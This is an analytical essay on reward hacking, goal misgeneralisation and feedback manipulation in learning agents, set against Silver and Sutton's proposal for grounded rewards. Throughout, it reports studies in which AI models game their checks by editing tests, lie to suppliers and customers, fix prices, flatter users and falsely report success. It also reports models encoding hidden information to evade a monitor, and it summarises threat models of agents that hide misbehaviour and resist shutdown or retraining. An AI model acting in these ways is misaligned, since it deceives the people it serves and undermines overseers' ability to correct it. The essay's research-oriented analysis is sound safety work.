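AI systems face something like an exam when developers reward them for passing software tests. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues include coding agents that rewrite the tests. An agent that edits a test so that its faulty program passes is much like a teacher who alters an answer sheet. The survey sorts reward hacking into four levels, from surface tricks such as padding an answer, to shortcuts in the reasoning, to exploiting a judge's blind spots, to changing the tests, logs or tools that produce the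 score. Wang and colleagues expect models to move up these levels as they become more capable.

Training on a checker can also produce skills that carry over to new tests. AlphaProof's success at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad is a partial example. AlphaProof could not alter its proof checker, and the problems were new to it, but it also trained on variations of those problems during the contest.

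### Profit: what models do when told to make money

Companies usually profit by giving customers something they want. They can also profit by colluding, which is why the United States has had a law against price-fixing, the Sherman Act, since 1890.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, has put language models in a similar position. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it, and dissatisfied customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Each refund lowers that balance, so the model has a reason to refuse.

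The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) mainly revealed incompetence. Each task was simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. By September 2026 the better models were running the business competently, and their conduct had become the more interesting result. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both:

| Model (developer) | Average final balance | Conduct |
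|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

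Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. On day 6 of the simulated year in one run, Opus 5.5 told a supplier that a competitor was charging it $1.00 for a soda. It was paying the competitor $1.35 and had asked for $1.00 without success. The supplier matched the invented price.

That lie was profitable, but the model that never lied made the most money overall. A capable enough agent can apparently earn a high profit honestly, even when its instructions don't reward honesty. Five models are too few to show whether honesty helps or hurts in general, because they also differ in skill.

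In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Sizov (2026) describes one cartel in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of a game from July 2026. The models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, judging Sol's behaviour competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the managers to punish it.

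TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs and paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but it later proposed similar arrangements. Because it already knew the rule, a better explanation of the law would probably not have been enough to stop it.

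Results varied across Anthropic's models, with no steady trend. Inc. reported that Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, exploited a rival in a desperate position and lied to customers about refunds. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the later Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and had stopped the other misconduct. It also earned less than Opus 4.7, which Andon Labs suspected was due to its much longer reasoning rather than its better conduct. Andon Labs' explanation was that the longer reasoning made Opus 4.8 compress its memory more often, so it lost information about the business.

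The next model reversed some of the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would still appear in about one comparison in ten, so the difference is suggestive at best. Opus 5 then colluded in every competitive game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. The two played against different rivals, and Opus 5.5's rivals did not collude either.

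The target was still money throughout these changes, so the differences must come largely from how each developer trained its models before the test. Vending-Bench tests what finished models do when told to maximise profit. It can't show what values a model would acquire if profit were its training reward, as Silver and Sutton propose. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about cartels and hard bargaining, so a model in the test may be imitating a ruthless shopkeeper.

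Other researchers have extended these tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists benchmarks built around online stores and a supermarket, and notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues ran small simulated businesses in *Claude Coke* (2026), many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and that agents often chose harmful ones, such as illicit trade on the dark web. A profit target may therefore be most dangerous when a business is failing, and a test with successful agents could miss this.

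### Profit: what training for sales does

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to compete. The models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each had about eight billion parameters. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, based on a real Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, all run by a third language model, chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to produce pitches like the winning one. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

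El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new products. They measured how far its share of customers' choices exceeded 50%, and used another model, GPT-4o, to find pitches that misrepresented the product:

| Model and training method | Sales gain | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
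| Qwen, winning pitches and reasons | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and reasons | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, but it was rare to begin with. Qwen's largest increase, which El and Zou report as 57%, amounts to about five extra misleading pitches per thousand. Larger increases in misrepresentation did not consistently bring larger gains in sales. Qwen became more misleading but its sales rose almost not at all, whereas Llama's most successful version became only slightly more misleading. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% rise in sales together with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods.

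El and Zou ran similar experiments in which the models wrote campaign messages to win votes and social media posts to win engagement. Across all three tasks, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Training for engagement with the second method almost tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training reduced Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, but both Llama models became more likely to encourage harmful behaviour.

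El and Zou also tested pairs of product descriptions on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The training had therefore taught the model something that persuades humans as well as simulated customers. However, the participants didn't buy anything or receive a product that failed to match its description.

This missing step matters for Silver and Sutton's proposal because income from a sale is a consequence for the seller, and so a grounded reward, even though the buyer prejudges the product by choosing a pitch before it arrives. A reward that also counted returns, complaints and repeat purchases would give the model an incentive to describe products accurately. It would not cover every harm, since a customer may never discover that a battery has half the stated capacity.

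### How soon the failures appeared and who noticed

Misconduct for profit appeared quickly. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers within a simulated week, and El and Zou's models changed after a single pass through their training examples. The failure of a health measure can take much longer to appear. The drugs in CAST improved heartbeat readings, and only a comparison of deaths revealed the harm. Narrow teaching can go unnoticed until the pupil starts a course that requires the missing topics.

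In most of these cases, the people who detected the failure had information that was not part of the reward. The CAST researchers had a placebo group, Pan and colleagues had a separate true reward, and Andon Labs could read the models' private reasoning. The supplier who matched an invented quote had none of this information.

Noticing a problem was not always enough to correct it. Customers who asked for a refund and didn't get one knew it immediately, but their complaints had no effect on the bank balance that the model was maximising. In the Arena, models could report problems to a management address, which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never intervened. Silver and Sutton expect users' complaints to change an agent's reward, which would be a real improvement. But the user of a business agent is its owner, who may not object when customers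 are denied refunds.

Some repairs are also harder than others. Pan and colleagues' glucose agent would need a reward term for the price of insulin, which is easy to add once someone decides that cost matters. HeartSteps' designers could revise the app between its four deployments. A company can refund customers it has overcharged, if it can find them, but no correction can help a patient who died while taking a drug. Waiting for bad outcomes and then adjusting the reward is therefore reasonable for vending machines but unacceptable for many medical decisions, even if the learning method is the same.

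### Where human cases are weak evidence

The doctors in CAST acted on a plausible theory about irregular heartbeats that turned out to be wrong. The trial is good evidence that a measure can predict an outcome without controlling it, and the same problem would apply equally to an AI agent rewarded on that measure. But CAST involved no learning agent, so it doesn't show whether an AI agent would look for ways to exploit the measure.

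Cheating teachers come closer to exploiting a measure, but they had their own motives, such as keeping their jobs or protecting their schools, and most presumably knew that altering answers was wrong. An agent trained only on exam results might not know this, and would then lack a teacher's scruples and fear of getting caught. A teacher's way of cheating also tends to stay in one school, whereas a company can distribute an agent's policy to a million pupils in one software update.

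However, developers can examine agents in ways that no school could examine its staff. They can record every message, limit the available actions and run the same agent hundreds of times under slightly different conditions, as Ghosh and colleagues did with HeartSteps. Andon Labs found several lies only because it could compare a model's reasoning with the email the model sent. Developers can also start with small deployments. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents chose the stock and set the prices, and customers could message them directly.

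The vending-machine models resemble people more than Silver and Sutton's agents would, because they learned about business from human writing. El and Zou's experiment is closer to what Silver and Sutton propose, since training on customers' choices changed how the models behaved. But those models also started from human text, and the customers were simulated.

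## When the agent can influence the feedback that corrects it

Silver and Sutton rely on users' complaints and signs of distress to correct an agent's reward. This assumes that people's reactions reflect what the agent has done to them, and that the agent leaves the correction process alone. An agent that plans over months may have reasons to interfere with both the reactions and the correction process.

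### How a plan can include the ratings

Suppose the fitness assistant's reward function still favours steps, so plan A yields a reward of 1.025 a week and plan B, which includes more sleep, yields 0.85. The user rates the assistant every four weeks. After four weeks on plan A, the exhausted user gives it a 3, the reward function changes, and the assistant recommends plan B for the other 48 weeks of the year. Under the original weights, the correction reduces the year's total reward by 48 × 0.175 = 8.4.

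The assistant could instead switch to plan B for the week before each rating. The rested user gives it an 8, and the weights stay as they are. Thirteen easy weeks lower the total reward by 13 × 0.175, or about 2.3, so this plan is much better by the original weights. An assistant that looked only one week ahead would never choose it, because an easy week lowers that week's reward and the benefit comes later.

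Choosing when to ask for ratings and praising every workout are mild forms of *pleasing the user without helping*. With more time, the assistant could *change what the user wants*, for instance by persuading them that constant exhaustion is a sign of progress. The user's high ratings would then be sincere. This is hard to police because good coaches also change what people want.

An assistant that controlled devices could *alter the sensors*, as with the tracker on the paint shaker. It could also *avoid correction* by steering the user away from the settings page, or by keeping a copy of itself that still used the old weights. Altering sensors and avoiding correction require more access than the first two methods, which need only conversation.

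Even an agent that trains only on steps and sleep, not on user feedback, has a reason to influence that feedback, because the user's ratings can change its weights.

### Models that learned to please

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

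Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

This correction was fast and successful, but the model did nothing to resist it. The ratings had also helped cause the problem and then made the update look ready for release. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring the ratings closer to grounded rewards, because users would judge advice after living with the results. It would also reward a model for influencing how users feel months later.

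Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced much worse behaviour in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

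In another task, users described temptations such as drug use or theft, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

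The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to catch.

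Grounded rewards would help with some of this, because a traveller who reaches the airport without a ticket will not give a thumbs-up. But in a third task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. Those who did it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the dangers. The high ratings followed a real consequence, at least within the simulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. They also trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. Their results are therefore little evidence of how agents that plan over months would behave.

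More recent work suggests that what a model can see about its users determines whether it singles out a few or flatters everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. This reward was grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, as a reader's reaction to a joke would be.

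The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34% of these at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the increase, which averaged 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

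When Zhang and colleagues let the model see users' goals during training, it learned to endorse at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whatever they had done. It became stricter than the original model toward posters who were at fault but had other goals. A fitness assistant that had known its user for months would probably be closer to this case.

Real people seem less fond of flattery than these simulated users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The margin depended heavily on who was rating. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in their own conversations. For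 the same kind of claim, raters in Community Alignment, who come from five countries, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Silver and Sutton's users would be more like the Chatbot Arena voters.

Personal information can also increase sycophancy without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user's profile directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

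### When an agent can rig its own lessons

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. In its main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so it brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. The child knows the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother.

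Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. The penalty makes asking her worse under both reward functions, and the child accepts it only to end up with the easier goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *riggable*. A process is unriggable if

expected learned reward function under policy π = the same for every policy π

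The user of a fitness assistant might say on a Monday morning that sleep matters most, and on a sunny Saturday that steps do. If steps are easier to increase, an assistant that can choose when to ask will ask on Saturdays.

A riggable process can also give an agent a reason not to ask. In a simulated version of the career example, both parents would say "doctor". The agent could predict this, but their answer affects its reward only if it asks, and until then it treats the two careers as equally likely. It therefore goes straight for the money, expecting a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the penalty for one move. By the parents' standard, it earns −0.1.

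Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to earn the reward for losing instead. With either choice, white and black are equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the expected reward function is the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for losing.

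The stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the learned reward depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own reward. It can't influence the reward if it must maximise what someone wrote an hour ago, or what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

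User ratings are not yet fixed when the agent acts, so the agent can influence them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a reward-learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on such modifications, so the flexibility that lets users correct the reward also gives the agent a way to influence it.

### Tampering with the reward and the sensors

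*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into two kinds. An agent can tamper with the reward function, either by editing it or by influencing the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the information the reward function receives.

In their example of the first kind, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants only diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on certain squares to switch the values itself. What it does depends on how it evaluates plans:

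| How the agent evaluates a plan | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything |
| By its current reward function, allowing for later changes in its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, as if that function would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

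The fitness assistant that timed its easy weeks was of the second type. It judged the whole year by its original weights and predicted that a bad rating would change its later recommendations. An assistant of the third type would plan as if it would recommend plan A all year, so it would have no reason to protect its weights.

The third design is a promising option for Silver and Sutton, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that some standard learning algorithms may already behave this way. But it assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent may also waste effort, for example by collecting rocks that it later has to remove. The design doesn't improve the reward either, so an agent rewarded for high ratings could still seek them through flattery.

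Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that try to work out what the reward function would have been if they had followed a fixed, safe policy. Such an agent has no reason to manipulate its user, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the safe policy would never have had a fitness user try plan A, the agent may ignore the user's complaint that plan A is exhausting.

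An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens is tampering with its sensor. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. An assistant that had put the user's step tracker on a paint shaker would believe the user was still on the sofa, so it would earn nothing for the extra steps. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

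### Train, observe, fix

Developers usually deal with bad behaviour by training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. Byrnes mentions the racing game Coast Runners, in which an agent scored points by driving its burning boat in circles. The agent's developers could add rewards for following the course and retrain it. Byrnes agrees that this "usual agent debugging loop" works well and will keep working for a while.

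He expects it to fail when agents become good enough at planning in the real world. An agent whose goal differs from its developers' would treat a possible shutdown or retraining as an obstacle and prepare for it, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well while being watched, so that the developers see nothing to fix, and secretly copy itself to other computers.

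Byrnes adds that earlier, clumsier attempts at deception might not serve as a warning, because developers would train away the visible signs, think they had solved the problem and carry on.

An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can teach a model to conceal information even if the model has no larger plan. A Google model summarised loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used each summary to accept or reject the application. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

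After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model didn't mention nationality, but it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on that tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in its tone. The monitor's penalty therefore probably didn't cause this behavior, but the monitor also failed to detect it.

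This supports Byrnes's claim that good behaviour under observation can be misleading, but it doesn't show an agent foreseeing its own retraining and acting to prevent it, which his argument also requires. The model only had to coordinate two steps, whereas an agent avoiding correction for months would have to keep up its deception in many changing situations.

### Whether usefulness forces a solution

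A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable agents. An agent that fakes its test results is a poor programmer, so companies have a commercial reason to fix this, and the tools they develop could also make more powerful agents safe. Byrnes replied that he expects ordinary debugging to deal with flagrant lying and cheating in current systems, because developers can detect these as easily as a wrong answer in mathematics.

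The reply is persuasive for failures that the customer notices and dislikes. It is weaker when the customer benefits from the failure, as the owner of a vending machine does when the agent refuses refunds, or enjoys it, as many GPT-4o users apparently did. It also doesn't cover an agent that is useful for years while it prepares to resist correction, because a company would have no commercial reason to fix that agent until it stopped being useful.

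### Whether slow experiments leave enough time

Silver and Sutton also argue that learning from physical experience takes time. Even if AI helps design a drug, for example, nobody can complete the trials overnight. They suggest this may act as "a natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself, which would give people more time to notice problems and respond.

Having to wait for real-world results slows an agent's learning, but people have to wait for the same evidence. The doctors in the heart-drug trial could not learn that the treatment was deadly until patients had died. Running many copies of an agent also speeds up its learning. With a million users, the fitness assistant collects more than 19,000 years' worth of weekly results in one week. It still can't see the effects of a three-month plan in less than three months, but it can learn very quickly which messages produce high ratings.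 And the wait limits only learning, so an agent that already knows how to send a persuasive email can do so immediately.

Simulation removes much of the delay. AlphaProof could generate a hundred million proofs because it didn't have to wait for physical events. In Silver and Sutton's example of an agent searching for stronger materials, the agent gets its rewards from a materials simulator. An agent can also practise in its own world model, so the fitness assistant could try thousands of plans there before recommending one. The delay may slow learning least at Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, if its agent learns mainly in an artificial world.

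How much this matters depends on how well simulated experience carries over to reality. Silver and Sutton write that earlier agents trained in simulators failed to transfer their skills to open-ended problems. If transfer stays difficult, real experiments will continue to limit the pace in medicine and materials science. If it becomes easier, an agent could develop most of its skills before it acts in the real world, leaving much less time to correct it.

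Training in simulation has a safety advantage because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it gives an agent no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. For example, an agent trained only to prove theorems has no users to flatter. But a simulator for fitness coaching would need simulated users, and the models studied by Williams and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues learned to please or manipulate simulated users.

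### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to remove the incentive for long manipulative plans, even if nobody can detect them. They call it MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects actions that increase the discounted return, whereas MONA counts only the next reward, r₁, and selects actions that increase

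r₁ + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made before the results are known. A fitness coach might approve a hard week of training because it should lower the user's heart rate in a month, but would see no reason to approve an easy week just before a rating. Next month's rating isn't used to train this week's action, so the assistant doesn't learn to manipulate the rating.

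The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the loan task, the model trained with MONA no longer used nationality. In a programming task, a model wrote tests and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so bad code earned a high reward. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In a simple grid game, the ordinary agent pushed a block in front of a camera to score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

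The approval must not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers based approval on the results after another model finished the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned. The overseer therefore has to judge plans in advance, which is the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind. AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move that baffled top Go players, would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA. Byrnes considers the method too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will probably need long-term goals.

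MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to make a bad plan look good to the overseer, and it can't prevent single-step failures such as flattery. One proposed remedy for flattery is to show raters the simulated outcome of advice before they judge it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that judging by outcomes can bring back the multi-step manipulation that MONA prevents. They think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking in current systems, so they recommend MONA for those systems only where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

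Developers could also compromise by letting the agent optimise a few steps ahead and using approval for anything later. In the camera game, optimising further ahead generally improved performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to optimise further ahead to complete the task at all. Even with very inaccurate approval, the researchers could find a number of steps at which the agent did the task well and left the camera alone.

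## From reward to the agent's own motives

When an agent chooses between plans, it hasn't yet received a reward for any of them. It has to rely on the value function and policy it learned in training. The value function predicts the reward, and the policy picks the action. Past rewards shaped both, and both can go wrong in situations unlike those the agent trained on.

Suppose that every user in a fitness assistant's training exercised at a gym, and that the reward was the later fall in resting heart rate. Because good readings followed gym visits, the value function may have learned to predict a high reward whenever the user's phone is at a gym. If so, it will wrongly predict a high reward for a receptionist who sits at a gym's front desk all day, and the assistant will recommend extra shifts. The error is in the value function. The reward function will correctly give the extra shifts no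 reward, because they won't lower the receptionist's heart rate.

Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent trained on a correct reward but learned a different goal, and the difference shows only in new situations, where the agent scores badly on that reward. In reward hacking, the agent instead scores highly on a faulty reward.

### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

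A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it was good at avoiding hazards, so it probably picked up most of its coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the value function and the policy separately. The value function's prediction was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and whether or not there was a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot with the highest predicted value. The reward was for the coin, the value function was highest near the wall, and the policy was to move right. A developer who had inspected only the value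 function would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where finding keys was the hard part. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake rather than only as a means to the reward.

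Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. The variety has to separate the coin from the right-hand end, however. The original levels already differed in many ways, but the coin was always at that end.

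Silver and Sutton's agents would encounter plenty of variety among real users, and they would keep learning. As *Two notions of a goal* points out, an agent that learns continually is trained while it acts. For example, if heart rates didn't change for a few weeks, the assistant would stop recommending shifts at the front desk. Byrnes accepts that the reward corrects the value function after a plan has been carried out, but this correction comes too late if the plan was to escape correction.

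### Turning down a reward

The CoinRun agent was mistaken about where the reward was, but an agent can also predict a reward correctly and avoid it. Byrnes's example is a person who won't try a highly addictive drug. He regards the brain as a reinforcement learning system whose reward function covers things like pain and eating when hungry. The drug would produce a large reward, but the person's value function rates taking it as bad, and the person acts on the value function. Some people go further and change the reward to match, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram to make drinking unpleasant.

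Avoiding the drug is sensible from the person's point of view. Byrnes asks readers to imagine instead that they wrote the reward function and want the agent to follow it. An assistant that had come to value long walks might avoid any experience that would teach it to value rest, and its developers would struggle to predict what it would end up pursuing.

Alex Turner made a more general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his account, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and those thoughts need not be about reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza becomes more likely to think "the pizza shop is nearby" next time. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but pressing it would strengthen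 the robot's tendency to press buttons. A robot that wants rubbish in bins can foresee that it would then put less rubbish in them, so it has a reason to leave the button alone, just as the person has a reason to avoid the drug.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training also favours agents that go to red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who mostly want other things.

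Turner's argument is narrower than its title suggests. In 2023 he added a note limiting it to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a model of the world. Silver and Sutton, however, want agents that plan with such a model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection by the writer Gwern that a broad range of algorithms do aim at reward. An agent that imagines possible futures and scores each one with its reward function aims at reward much more directly than a robot that tidies out of habit.

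The argument also works best if the agent acquires its goals before it knows what a reward is. A pretrained language model has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. Even his pizza example is ambiguous, since he thinks most people would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the reverse.

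### Signs of reward-seeking in 2026

A model motivated to help its user and a model motivated to get a high score behave identically whenever the grader, the automated process that scores outputs, rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these motives by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos describing a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and trained the second on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is probably seeking reward.

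The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law as training progressed. Its choices among the other three changed comparatively little.

They then tried a question of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the invented documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the other way round. The model broke its promise at these rates:

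| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A developer who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, which it learned to pass by editing the tests. On one style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

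The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs. It also doesn't refute Turner. A model that breaks a promise to please its grader has not tried to seize the grading process, and the method can't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people it is supposed to serve.

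*Physics of RL* (2026) offers a mathematical model of why this might happen. In each training environment, an agent can succeed either through a skill specific to that environment or by working out what earns the reward. The agent practices each specific skill mostly in one environment but practices reasoning about reward in all of them. With enough different environments, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it starts out rare. The model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as specific skills do. The essay proposes experiments to check the model but reports none on real training.

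Varied levels taught the CoinRun agent to stop relying on the right-hand end of the level, but they could teach a more sophisticated agent to look for whatever is being scored. Silver and Sutton's general assistant would be an extreme case, because its reward function might depend on heart rate for one user and Spanish exam results for the next. Working out what the current reward function measures would help it with every user.

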